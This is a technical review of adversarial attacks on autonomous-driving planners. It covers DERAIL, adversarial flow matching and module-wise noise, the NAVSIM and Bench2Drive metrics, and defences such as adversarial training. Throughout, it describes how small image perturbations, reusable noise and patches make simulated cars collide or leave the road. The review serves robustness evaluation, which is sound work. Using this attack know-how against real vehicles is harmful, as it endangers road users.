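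The tracker also makes up for missed detections. With settings from Baidu Apollo, an open driving platform, it drops an object only after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses 9.6% of frames independently, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. At a miss rate of 98%, the chance is 89%. Real misses probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look alike, so discarding detections independently may make the tracker look more reliable than it is.

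The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. The detector, YOLOv2, never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate on the unaltered sign, averaged over the same ranges, is 66.4%, so the attack added about five points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the vehicle. An attacker usually trains a patch on signs of many sizes, drawn uniformly from a range. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a width of

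s = f · L / D,

where f is the focal length of the camera. At a constant speed v and η frames per second, the number of frames in which the sign has a width near s is proportional to

η · L · f / (v · s²).

The car therefore sees the sign four times as often at half a given apparent size as at that size. Their first change was to train on this distribution. Their second was to leave out sizes that cannot affect the outcome, which occur when the sign is too close for the car to brake in time or too far away for the detector to find a clean sign.

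With both changes, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. The rate was 20% with the size distribution alone and 28% with the restricted range alone. These averages exclude settings in which the car ran the sign without any attack.

The original result of zero depends on the car as well as the attack. When the researchers reduced the braking from 6.0 to 3.4 metres per second squared, one of the original attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with another set. At 35 miles per hour, the gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to about 36, so the car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the attack works well. The car also hit a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt printed with an existing attack in 47% of runs, before any redesign of the attack. However, the researchers give no collision rate for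 an ordinary T-shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of those collisions.

These experiments used a modular system with a separate tracker. An end-to-end planner may have no tracker to make up for a few bad frames, so the result of zero may not apply to it. More recent work has tested end-to-end planners directly, either by scoring a single planned path or by letting the planner drive in a simulator.

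### Scoring a planned path with the PDM Score

The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) uses recorded drives. It gives the planner the camera images from one moment, takes the path it plans for the next four seconds, and simulates a car following that path. Other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The benchmark then calculates the PDM Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

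NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) compares the distance the car covered with an estimate of the most it could safely have covered. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any point the car would soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and heading. C (comfort) depends on the car's acceleration and how abruptly it changes.

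In the invented scene with the stopped van, several different paths might receive these scores:

| Planned path | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the van, as it should | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Stops much too early | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Never sets off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Gets dangerously close to the van | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
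| Hits the van | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A car that never moves gets almost the same score as one that nearly crashes, and averaging over many scenes hides even more differences. If the planner normally scores 0.96 and an attack causes a collision in 10% of scenes, the average falls to 0.86. It falls by the same amount if the attack causes no collisions but reduces progress from 0.9 to 0.67 in every scene. An evaluator should therefore report how often NC and DAC drop to zero, as well as the average score.

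*S2Planner* (2026) warns that readers cannot reconstruct the average score from the averages of its parts. Suppose the car hits a van in one scene and leaves the road in another. Both scenes score 0, but NC and DAC each average 0.5, and putting those averages into the formula could give a score of up to 0.25.

The first version of the score does not cover traffic lights or stop signs, so an attack that makes the planner run a red light costs nothing unless the car also crashes. The second version adds checks on driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a further measure of comfort. *SparseDriveV2* gives its formula as

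Extended PDM Score = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16,

where DDC stands for driving direction, TL for traffic lights, LK for lane keeping and EC for the added comfort check. Running a red light now reduces the score to zero.

The benchmark also provides a rough reference point for attacks. A small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration and navigation goal but no images scores 65.6 out of 100, while TransFuser, a planner that combines cameras and lidar, scores 84.0. If an attack lowers a planner's score from 84 to about 66, the planner drives roughly as well as one that receives no images. A much lower score suggests that the altered images are misleading the planner, although a planner trained with images may also drive badly when they are merely useless.

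NAVSIM queries the planner only once per scene, so one altered image determines four seconds of driving and the planner can't correct its path. This makes attacks on single frames look more dangerous than they are. Replayed traffic can also exaggerate the danger, because replayed vehicles don't react to the attacked car and may drive into its path when a real driver would have braked.

It can also hide danger, because the benchmark does not count a collision from behind as the planner's fault. An attack that makes the car brake suddenly in front of a lorry may therefore incur no penalty. Four seconds is also too short for small errors to build up. The collision rates that Bouzidi and colleagues measured on recorded scenes are open-loop results too, and an evaluator should read them with the same reservations.

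### Letting the planner drive in Bench2Drive

A closed-loop test removes some of these problems. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides one in CARLA, a driving simulator that renders camera images with computer graphics. The planner receives an image and chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, and the next image shows the scene from the new position. Other road users react to the car. The benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around a difficult situation. The drawback is that the planner sees rendered images, which are less realistic than photographs.

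The main result is the Driving Score, the average over all routes of

route completion × p₁ × p₂ × …,

with one penalty factor p for each infraction. Wang, Jiang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. The benchmark also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction.

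For the eight planners with results on both benchmarks, the PDM Score predicted the order of the Driving Scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision part of the PDM Score was a much weaker predictor, at 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. None of the planners was under attack, and the relation between the two benchmarks could be quite different if an attack caused errors that last for one frame or errors that keep growing.

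*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found faults in Bench2Drive that could distort a robustness test. Across eight planners, the benchmark's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. An attack that stops the car could therefore raise its comfort score.

The benchmark's default controller can also override the planner's steering and steer towards the next point on the route. When the researchers turned this off, UniAD's Driving Score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of another planner, VAD, hardly changed. An evaluator who attacked UniAD under the default settings might conclude that it resists the attack when the controller is doing much of the steering.

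A car that ignored its cameras and drove towards the route points at five metres per second scored 48.57 on the same ten routes, so a planner that still scores 50 under attack may be getting very little from its cameras. Small differences in score also mean little, because Wang, Jiang and colleagues put the variation between repeated runs of the same planner at about five points.

### A flow-matching attack on a planner that is driving

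Zeng and colleagues tested their attack, Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM), on recorded images and in closed loop. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an image, here in a single step. AFM takes the compressed code of a camera image and runs this step backwards to find the noise that would produce it. It then changes the noise, runs the step forwards with a slightly altered direction, and rebuilds the image.

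The attack can change each value of the noise and of the direction by at most 0.03. Together, these changes can directly shift each value of the code by up to 0.06, and the network's response to the changed noise can shift it further. The attack adjusts the changes over 50 rounds to push the planner's internal image features as far as possible from their normal values, with extra weight on the road. It does not aim for a collision or a particular path. It needs gradients from the part of the planner that processes images, but not from the part that chooses the path.

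Zeng and colleagues counted an attack on recorded images as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane, but they do not give a threshold for straying too far. Against TransFuser, AFM succeeded on 69% of complex scenes and 88% of ordinary ones. Against SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, it succeeded on 87% of daytime images and 86% of night-time images.

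The closed-loop test covered only SimLingo, on ten Bench2Drive routes, with an attack on one frame in ten. SimLingo completed every route without an attack, but with AFM its average route completion fell to 17.29% and its off-road rate rose to 40.06%. The table compares AFM with the other attacks in the study. PerC-AL and NCF alter colours, and DiffAttack uses a different kind of image generator.

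| Attack | Success on recorded daytime images | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes where the car got stuck | LPIPS while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| PGD | 95% | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% | 0.525 |
| AFM | 87% | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.075 |
| Single gradient step | 79% | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% | 0.594 |
| PerC-AL | 71% | 11% | 26% | 1.4 | 50% | 0.237 |
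| DiffAttack | 60% | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 70% | 0.117 |
| NCF | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.184 |

Under the NCF attack, the car never moved, so it completed 0% of the route but hit nothing and never left the road. NCF would be the most destructive attack if judged by route completion alone. Zeng and colleagues point this out and distinguish attacks that freeze the car from attacks that steer it into danger. Freezing is harmless at the start of a route, though it would be dangerous on a motorway.

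The order of the attacks almost reverses between the two tests. NCF was the least successful on recorded images but reduced route completion the most. PGD was the most successful on recorded images, yet the car completed more of the route under PGD than under any other attack except the single gradient step. The settings may have differed between the tests, but the reversal shows that an open-loop success rate can be a poor predictor of how an attack affects the car when it drives.

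AFM is not clearly on the dangerous side of the distinction either. The car got stuck on six of the ten routes under AFM and on seven under DiffAttack. It had more collisions per route under PGD and the single gradient step, partly because it drove farther and had more chances to hit something.

The strongest evidence for AFM is its off-road rate of 40.06%, but it is unclear what that rate measures. With ten routes, the share of routes on which the car left the road would be a multiple of 10%, so the figure is probably the share of the driven distance that lay off the road. A car that completes 17% of a 150-metre route drives about 26 metres, so it would be off the road for roughly ten metres, which can still be enough to kill someone.

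The ten routes may also have been easy. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran SimLingo without an attack on all 220 routes, and it succeeded on 71%. If every route were equally hard, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 3%. Zeng and colleagues do not list red-light violations, so their perfect result may include routes the benchmark would count as failures.

### Whether the closed-loop result concerns small noise

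The closed-loop results for PGD do not show what small pixel noise does to a moving car. The PGD images had an average LPIPS of 0.525, whereas the highest for any image in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack, which kept pixel changes within eight levels, was 0.385. The two attacks used different kinds of images, but a gap this large suggests that PGD had a much bigger budget. Zeng and colleagues do not state the budget for PGD or for the single gradient step, so nobody can repeat the comparison or place it on the usual scale. AFM's LPIPS was far lower, but its limits do not apply to pixel values.

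AFM also needed about 6.7 seconds to alter each frame on a powerful graphics card. CARLA runs at 20 steps per second but can pause until a calculation finishes. In that time, a real car receiving frames at the same rate would get 134 more, and at 50 km/h it would travel 93 metres, more than half of a typical Bench2Drive route.

Zeng and colleagues accept that the attack is too slow to alter every frame and suggest altering a single frame at a critical moment, such as just before a junction. This reduces the number of calculations but not the delay, since the altered frame would still be 6.7 seconds old when it was ready. They also suggest printing the pattern on roadside objects, which would avoid the delay, but they have not tested this.

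The study has no random-noise control, and the closed-loop results especially need one. With NCF, the car never set off, which is odd because nine out of ten frames were untouched. A fault in the test software could produce the same result. Having the software process every tenth frame without changing it would rule this out. AFM needs a further control because compressing and rebuilding an image alters it slightly even without an attack. If SimLingo also drove badly on the rebuilt images, less of the failure could be attributed to the calculated changes.

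### How many failures the attack caused

Zeng and colleagues also tested transfer, by computing altered images on one planner and showing them to the other. Images made for SimLingo had little effect on TransFuser, with success rates of 3% to 13%. In the other direction the rates were much higher, and they were nearly the same for every attack:

| Attack computed on TransFuser | Success on SimLingo | Average path shift |
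|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.7% | 1.34 m |
| DiffAttack | 48.4% | 1.27 m |
| Single gradient step | 47.2% | 1.27 m |
| AFM | 46.7% | 1.19 m |
| PerC-AL | 45.8% | 1.21 m |
| NCF | 45.0% | 1.21 m |

SimLingo may produce many unsafe paths on these images even without an attack, perhaps because they differ from the images it normally receives. That would be a simpler explanation of these results than the one Zeng and colleagues give, which is that planners built on the same type of network share a weakness. Attacks that work in such different ways would be unlikely to transfer equally well. NCF even did better here than when it attacked SimLingo directly, where it succeeded on 32% of daytime images and 25% of night-time ones. The study does not report how often SimLingo's paths were unsafe without an attack.

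The path shifts show that the altered images changed SimLingo's output, since the shift without an attack is zero by definition. Random noise might have moved the paths just as far, so the shifts are not evidence that the direction of the perturbation mattered.

AFM's published success rate of 46.7% against SimLingo would be the same whether the planner's path was unsafe on 44% of the original images or on 5%. At 44%, AFM would have caused a net increase of 2.7 percentage points, equal to about 5% of the images on which the planner had been safe. At 5%, the net increase would be nearly 42 points.

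An evaluator can tell whether an attack caused a failure by running each scene with the original images, with random noise of the same size, and with the attack. A failure counts as caused by the attack only if the car was safe in the first two runs. In closed-loop tests, each condition needs several runs, because the same planner can crash on one run of a route and complete the next.

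## Running the attack and testing several budgets

An attack searches for a harmful perturbation and can fail to find one that exists, so the damage it causes is a lower limit on the damage possible within the budget. If a planner survives, it may be robust or the attack may have been poor. DERAIL, the attack that Bouzidi and colleagues published in June 2026, is a useful example because they varied the objective, the number of steps, the budget and the camera.

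Bouzidi and colleagues attacked DiffusionDrive, which refines and scores 20 typical trajectories, and three versions of the GTRS planner, which score 4,096 (GTRS-DP), 8,192 (GTRS-Aug) or 16,384 (GTRS-Dense) stored trajectories. The main tests perturbed only the front camera, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps of 2/255. The researchers added the noise to the full 1600 × 900 pixel frame and calculated the gradient through the later cropping and resizing, so the attack accounted for the shrinking of the image.

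### How a small margin flips the path

A planner that selects the highest-scoring trajectory gives PGD nothing to follow. A tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the same candidate on top, so the gradient of the selected path is zero. During the attack, Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a weighted average of the candidates:

τ_soft = p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂ + …, with pᵥ = exp(sᵥ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …),

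where τᵥ is a candidate path, sᵥ its score and pᵥ its weight.

In the invented scene with the stopped van, braking scored 0.81 and driving on scored 0.79, which gives them weights of 0.505 and 0.495. Suppose the braking path is 10 metres long and the driving-on path is 40. The average path is then about 24.9 metres long. A perturbation that lowers the braking score by 0.015 and raises the other by the same amount lengthens the average path by only about 20 centimetres, but it switches the planner's selection from the 10-metre path to the 40-metre one.

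Bouzidi and colleagues also offer a proof that small margins make these planners vulnerable. Let m be the margin between the score of the safe candidate and that of a dangerous one, and let L be the most that any score can change per unit of change in the planner's internal features. The two scores can move towards each other by at most 2L per unit, so a switch requires

feature change ≥ m / (2L).

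They present this amount of feature change as enough to switch the chosen path, but L is only an upper limit on how fast the scores change. The formula shows that smaller changes cannot switch the path, although larger ones might not switch it either. The evidence for the vulnerability therefore comes from the experiments. An evaluator could add to it by recording the score margin between the chosen path and the best-scoring unsafe path in every scene.

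The DERAIL loss has three terms, calculated only from the planned path. Forward aggression rewards a fast, straight path, boundary push rewards sideways movement, and sudden braking rewards abrupt changes of speed. No term uses the positions of other vehicles, so the attack causes collisions only indirectly, by making the car drive too fast or in the wrong place.

Bouzidi and colleagues removed each term in turn on a small subset of scenes. Removing forward aggression lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 63.3% to 40.5%, and removing boundary push lowered its off-road rate from 40.5% to 3.8%. Removing sudden braking had less effect, and it slightly raised GTRS-DP's collision rate, from 66.5% to 70.9%, probably because a car that brakes is less likely to hit something ahead.

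### Different objectives at the same budget

The main comparison used half of the NAVSIM test set. Each cell gives the PDM Score and the collision rate.

| Attack at 8/255 | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91, 1.0% | 0.78, 11.3% | 0.83, 9.5% | 0.83, 7.9% |
| Generic PGD | 0.77, 9.1% | 0.42, 29.8% | 0.46, 30.7% | 0.69, 8.0% |
| Encoder attack | 0.92, 1.0% | 0.62, 16.0% | 0.64, 11.2% | 0.67, 5.7% |
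| DP-Attacker | 0.60, 21.0% | 0.59, 17.9% | 0.46, 30.8% | 0.69, 7.5% |
| DERAIL | 0.37, 38.4% | 0.16, 50.7% | 0.22, 45.0% | 0.50, 25.8% |

Generic PGD maximises the planner's training loss. The encoder attack pushes the image features away from their normal values. DP-Attacker, an earlier attack on models that plan by removing noise from a random path, maximises the training loss with the model in training mode.

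The attack objective makes a large difference at a fixed budget. Generic PGD lowered DiffusionDrive's score from 0.91 to 0.77, while DERAIL lowered it to 0.37. Testing with a single attack can therefore be misleading. GTRS-Dense's collision rate rose only from 7.9% to 8.0% under generic PGD, but it reached 25.8% under DERAIL.

To check this explanation, Bouzidi and colleagues built a separate loss that represents a collision and measured how closely each attack's gradient aligned with that loss's gradient. A score of 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two drives, and DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07. The score for two random directions in an image of 4.3 million values would typically differ from zero by only about 0.0005, so DERAIL's alignment is strong.

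*RobustE2E* found something similar in UniAD, which has separate modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction and planning. Noise calculated to disrupt an intermediate task did the most damage to that task, but it generally damaged the plan less than noise calculated to disrupt the plan itself.

DERAIL's results are best quoted from its tables, because the paper's conclusion misreports one of them. It gives collision rates of 25.8% to 60.4%, but 60.4% is GTRS-DP's off-road rate, and GTRS-DP's collision rate is 50.7%. The tables also use different subsets, so only figures from the same table are comparable. For example, DERAIL's collision rate on DiffusionDrive is 38.4% in the main comparison, 44.3% in the comparison of cameras and 63.3% in the test of the loss terms.

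In the camera comparison, noise on the front camera did the most damage to all four planners, by a wide margin for GTRS. GTRS-DP's collision rate was 54.1% with noise on the front camera, 25.4% on the left and 18.9% on the right. DiffusionDrive was almost as vulnerable to noise on either side camera as on the front one, with a collision rate of about 41% for each side, and testing only the front camera would have missed this.

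The digital experiments lack a random-noise control. For DiffusionDrive, the encoder attack is a partial substitute, because it had the same budget and left the score and collision rate unchanged. This suggests that noise of this size, eight levels, is not enough by itself to harm this planner. However, the gradient of the encoder attack's loss is zero at the unaltered image, so a run that started there might barely have changed the image, and Bouzidi and colleagues do not say where it started. The same attack lowered the GTRS planners' scores by 0.16 to 0.19, but it is unknown how much of that drop random noise would also have caused.

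### Reading the budget sweep

Bouzidi and colleagues varied the budget on GTRS-Aug and kept the step size at two levels. The zero-budget row comes from another table that seems to cover the same scenes.

| Budget, in levels | PDM Score | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 11.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 30.4% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 44.9% | 39.2% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 50.6% | 43.0% |
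| 16 | 0.23 | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| 32 | 0.22 | 54.4% | 46.8% |

Much of the damage is already present at two levels, where the drop in PDM Score is 58% of the drop at 32 levels. The rise in collision rate is 44% of its total at two levels and 78% at four. Testing only at 8/255 would have missed this early damage, which matters for the comparison with sensor noise because two levels is not far above the roughly one level of noise in the earlier daytime example. The sweep should also have included one level, since the planner often fails even at the smallest budget tested.

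The percentages are all multiples of 0.5/79, which suggests that the sweep covered 79 scenes. The halves arise because hitting a static object counts as half a collision. With so few scenes, each rate has a standard error of up to about six percentage points, and the rise from 50.6% to 54.4% represents only three scenes.

At least part of the plateau above eight levels comes from the attack failing to find the worst perturbations. With 20 steps, the attack reached a collision rate of 54.4% at a budget of 32 levels, but with 50 steps it reached 60.8% at only eight levels. Every perturbation allowed at eight levels is also allowed at 32, so 54.4% cannot be the maximum at 32 levels. Part of the plateau could still reflect a limit on how badly the planner can fail, since a car cannot hit anything on an empty road.

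The fixed step size probably contributes. Twenty steps of two levels can change a pixel value by at most 40 levels, and the change reaches 32 levels only if nearly all the steps go in the same direction. If the directions were random, a value would typically end up about nine levels from its start. Most of the larger budget may therefore have gone unused.

At the smallest budget, the same step size causes the opposite problem, because a single step of two levels uses the whole budget. Apart from clipping at black and white, the attack can only leave a value unchanged or move it by the full two levels. Smaller steps might have found more damaging perturbations. An evaluator should scale the step size with the budget and, for each budget, increase the number of steps until the results stop changing.

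### What the attack success rate counts

DERAIL's main result is a 100% attack success rate on all four planners. Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it lowers the PDM Score by any amount. By this measure, the encoder attack succeeded against DiffusionDrive 44% of the time, even though the average score rose slightly.

The success rates also seem to count whole drives instead of single scenes. The rates fit counts out of 70 in the main comparison and out of 67 in the patch experiment, both close to the 68 drives in half of the test set. If so, a rate of 100% means that the average score fell on every drive, which is a much weaker claim than a failure in every scene.

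The patch experiment, which unlike the digital one has a random control, shows the effect clearly:

| Planner | Success rate, random patch | Success rate, DERAIL patch | Collisions: none, random, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.8% | 68.7% | 1.3%, 2.2%, 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 55.2% | 61.2% | 9.3%, 9.2%, 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.8% | 50.7% | 2.6%, 2.6%, 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.8% | 52.2% | 0.7%, 0.7%, 2.9% |

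Random patches "succeeded" about half the time, as expected of any harmless change that nudges the score up or down. On GTRS-Aug, the calculated patch had almost the same success rate as the random one but more than three times as many collisions. Collision rates are the better evidence, and by that measure the calculated patch was much more harmful than a random one on three of the four planners.

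### Reusing one perturbation, defending against it and moving it to another planner

Bouzidi and colleagues also calculated one full-frame perturbation in advance and added it to every frame. This was often nearly as damaging as a separate calculation for each frame:

| Planner | No attack | Same perturbation for all frames | New perturbation for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.9% | 34.7% | 44.3% |
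| GTRS-DP | 14.7% | 44.7% | 54.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.8% | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.1% | 15.2% | 37.3% |

These collision rates weaken the objection that an attacker has no time to calculate a perturbation, at least for an intruder who knows the planner's weights and can alter the camera feed. Bouzidi and colleagues trained and tested each of their patches on the same drive. If they also calculated the reused noise on the test scenes, it might do less harm on an unfamiliar road.

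They then tried three simple defences: random colour changes, smoothing, and adding Gaussian noise to the images. Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive most, raising its score under attack from 0.39 to 0.62 and cutting its collision rate from 44.3% to 27.2%. The defences made little difference to the GTRS planners, and adding noise lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.44 to 0.40.

Two further measurements would show how useful smoothing is. The first is the planner's score on smoothed images without an attack, because smoothing might also hide distant pedestrians. The second is the planner's score under an attack that includes the smoothing in its gradient calculation, because an attacker who knows about a defence can plan for it.

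Perturbations calculated for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on GTRS, which has a different design, and vice versa. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to the planners' different image encoders and input resolutions. Perturbations had a small effect across planners within the GTRS family, which share an encoder. Those calculated for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised its collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%, a difference of three scenes if this test also covered 79 scenes.

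Zeng and colleagues reported much stronger transfer, but this result is doubtful because SimLingo may often have been failing even without the attack. A manufacturer's private planner is therefore probably much safer from DERAIL than a public one, unless it uses a public image encoder. This protection could weaken if attackers improve their methods. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest calculating the noise on several planners at once, which might make it transfer better.

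### The early attack that included random noise

*Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) includes a control that DERAIL lacks, in which the signs of the perturbation are chosen at random. The target is a small NVIDIA network that turns one 320 × 160 pixel image into a steering value between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The attack takes a single gradient step, which adds or subtracts the same amount at every value in the image to push the steering left or right. The table gives the average change in the steering value over 800 attacks.

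| Budget, in levels | Random noise | New perturbation for each image | Same perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.49 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 2.45 | 0.13 |

With a budget of one level, the calculated noise had about 240 times the effect of random noise, and with eight levels about 90 times. The weighted-sum rule gives a factor of up to about √d, which is 392 for this image, so the measurements have the expected order of magnitude. They are strong evidence that the direction of the noise matters far more than its size, at least for this network. The result at 0.1 levels has no practical meaning because rounding to an 8-bit image would erase the perturbation.

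The reused perturbation stopped improving at a budget of about two levels. Wu and colleagues explain that a stronger pattern raises the steering value on some images and lowers it on others. Another possible explanation is the algorithm's stopping rule. The algorithm adjusts the perturbation only while the network steers the wrong way and stops once the steering changes sign. It doesn't try to push the steering further, so a larger budget brings little benefit.

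The attack worked while a simulated car was driving, and the car left the road within several seconds. The attack processed 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor and 600 to 700 on a graphics card. The network has only about 2.9 million weights, and the attack calculates one gradient per frame, while DERAIL calculates 20. The time an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the planner's size and on how good the perturbation has to be.

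### Noise inside the planner

Some attacks also add noise to the features that pass between a planner's modules. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked UniAD this way on recorded drives. They allowed eight levels of noise on the images and took ten steps, changing the images and four sets of internal features together to increase the combined error of all the modules.

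| Attack on UniAD | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Same image noise for all frames | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| New image noise for each frame | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Image noise and internal noise | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The two image attacks are adaptations of those by Wu and colleagues. The module-wise attack in the last row is not a fair comparison with them, because the attacker may also change numbers inside the planner, possibly in ways that no camera image would produce. An intruder who can write to the planner's memory could presumably replace the path itself, so this attack is more useful to a developer who wants to know which internal connections are fragile.

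These results also show that perception can fail almost completely without causing many collisions. Under the image attack with new noise for each frame, UniAD's tracking accuracy fell from 0.367 to 0.008, so it had practically stopped tracking other vehicles. Its planned path still led to a collision in only 2.27% of cases, perhaps because many of the recorded scenes had nothing nearby to hit.

*RobustE2E* extended the module-wise attack to a second planner, ST-P3, using five steps and a limit of 0.2 on changes to both the images and the internal features. This was the strongest attack overall, but noise of that size is plainly visible in the images. For internal features, a change of 0.2 could be large or negligible, because a typical value might be 0.01 or 100.

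The benchmark also includes 17 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as fog, blur and random noise, each at five strengths. The paper rates these as much less harmful than the attacks. Yet it reports that the random-noise category increased ST-P3's path error by 2.48 metres, while the attacks increased it by 1.30 metres on average. The larger figure may be a sum over several kinds of noise. If it is an average, ST-P3's sensitivity to ordinary noise deserves attention before its vulnerability to attacks.

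In closed loop, one fixed noise pattern with the same limit of 0.2 lowered ST-P3's driving score in the CARLA simulator from 88.2 to 29.5, averaged over six experiments. The experiment did not include a run with random noise of the same strength, so the car may have failed because the noise obscured the camera images. The same researchers also made a small robot car veer off at turns by changing its camera images in software by about 1% of the intensity scale. This perturbation is small, but the car ran a simple network in a test area of six square metres, and the researchers give no failure counts.

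### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training is the most common defence. During training, an attack alters the images, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* applies this to UniAD and VAD, adding noise to the images and between the modules. The method, MA2T, also adjusts the weight of each module's error during training. The table gives the average path error in metres. The L-infinity PGD attack uses a limit of 0.2 and five steps.

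| Attack | UniAD | UniAD with MA2T | VAD | VAD with MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Single gradient step | 2.18 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| L-infinity PGD | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack, a combination of attacks | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the defence adds 0.20 metres of error on normal images and removes 0.77 metres under the strongest attack in the table. For VAD, it adds 0.35 metres on normal images and removes at most 0.11 metres under attack. VAD's error on normal images with the defence is larger than its error under PGD without it, so on these figures the training was not worthwhile for VAD.

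The researchers also designed attacks for the defended planners. When they added noise to the images and between the modules to target the final path, UniAD's error rose to 5.97 metres without MA2T and 2.48 metres with it. The defence still helps, but the defended planner's error is much higher than the 1.78 metres under AutoAttack, so testing only with standard attacks would have made the defence look better than it is.

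In the CARLA simulator, a fixed noise pattern lowered UniAD's driving score from 39.4 to 37.9, and the MA2T defence raised it to 38.9. Both changes are well within the variation of about five points between repeated runs of the same planner. The noise lowered VAD's score from 37.7 to 25.6. With the defence, VAD scored 35.4 according to the results table but 26.9 according to the accompanying text. If the table is right, the defence worked for VAD in the simulator even though it performed poorly on recorded images.

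### Signs that an attack is too weak

Some results are impossible, or very unlikely, if an attack comes close to the worst case. An evaluator can look for them without knowing how robust the planner is.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More steps still increase the damage | The search had not finished | GTRS-Aug: 50.6% collisions after 20 steps, 60.8% after 50 |
| A larger budget does not help | It includes every perturbation of the smaller one, plus others | GTRS-Aug: 54.4% at both 16 and 32 levels |
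| One step beats many | The longer search could have kept the result of the first step | VAD: 0.96 m after one step, 0.93 m after PGD |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker could use the same perturbation | VAD: 1.21 m with noise from another model, 0.93 m with PGD |
| The attack makes driving better | The attacker could have changed nothing | VAD with MA2T: 1.08 m without an attack, 0.89 m under PGD |

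A plateau in the failure rate as the budget grows is harmless if the planner already fails in every scene where failure is possible. The evaluator can check this by removing the limit on the perturbation, which should let the attack replace the image with any other. If the planner still drives well in some scenes, either those scenes are easy or the attack is broken.

The last three signs all occur with VAD. Five steps may be too few, or something in the network may block useful gradients. In the black-box tests of VAD with MA2T, two of the three sources of transferred noise gave errors of 0.73 and 0.72 metres, about a third lower than the 1.08 metres without an attack. Noise made for other planners is unlikely to improve driving that much, so the tests may have used different images or the table may contain an error. In either case, the results do not show that VAD is robust.

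The study also states its L1 and L2 limits as 240 and 288,000, which appear to be swapped. A 1600 × 900 image has 1.44 million pixels, and changing each by 0.2 gives an L1 norm of 288,000 and an L2 norm of 240. If the software used the printed values, the L2 attack was practically unlimited and the L1 attack could barely change the image. Counting all three colour channels would increase both limits.

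DERAIL also has weaknesses. To save memory, Bouzidi and colleagues simplified GTRS-DP during the attack, reducing its proposals from 100 to 4 and its denoising steps to 5. For the GTRS planners, they also weighted the candidates in the averaged path only by imitation scores, which estimate how closely each candidate resembles human driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also use scores for collisions, road boundaries and progress when they choose a path. GTRS-Dense resisted DERAIL best, and Bouzidi and colleagues attribute its general resilience to these extra scores. Its resistance to DERAIL could also be due to the attack never targeting those scores, though GTRS-Aug has the same scores and did much worse.

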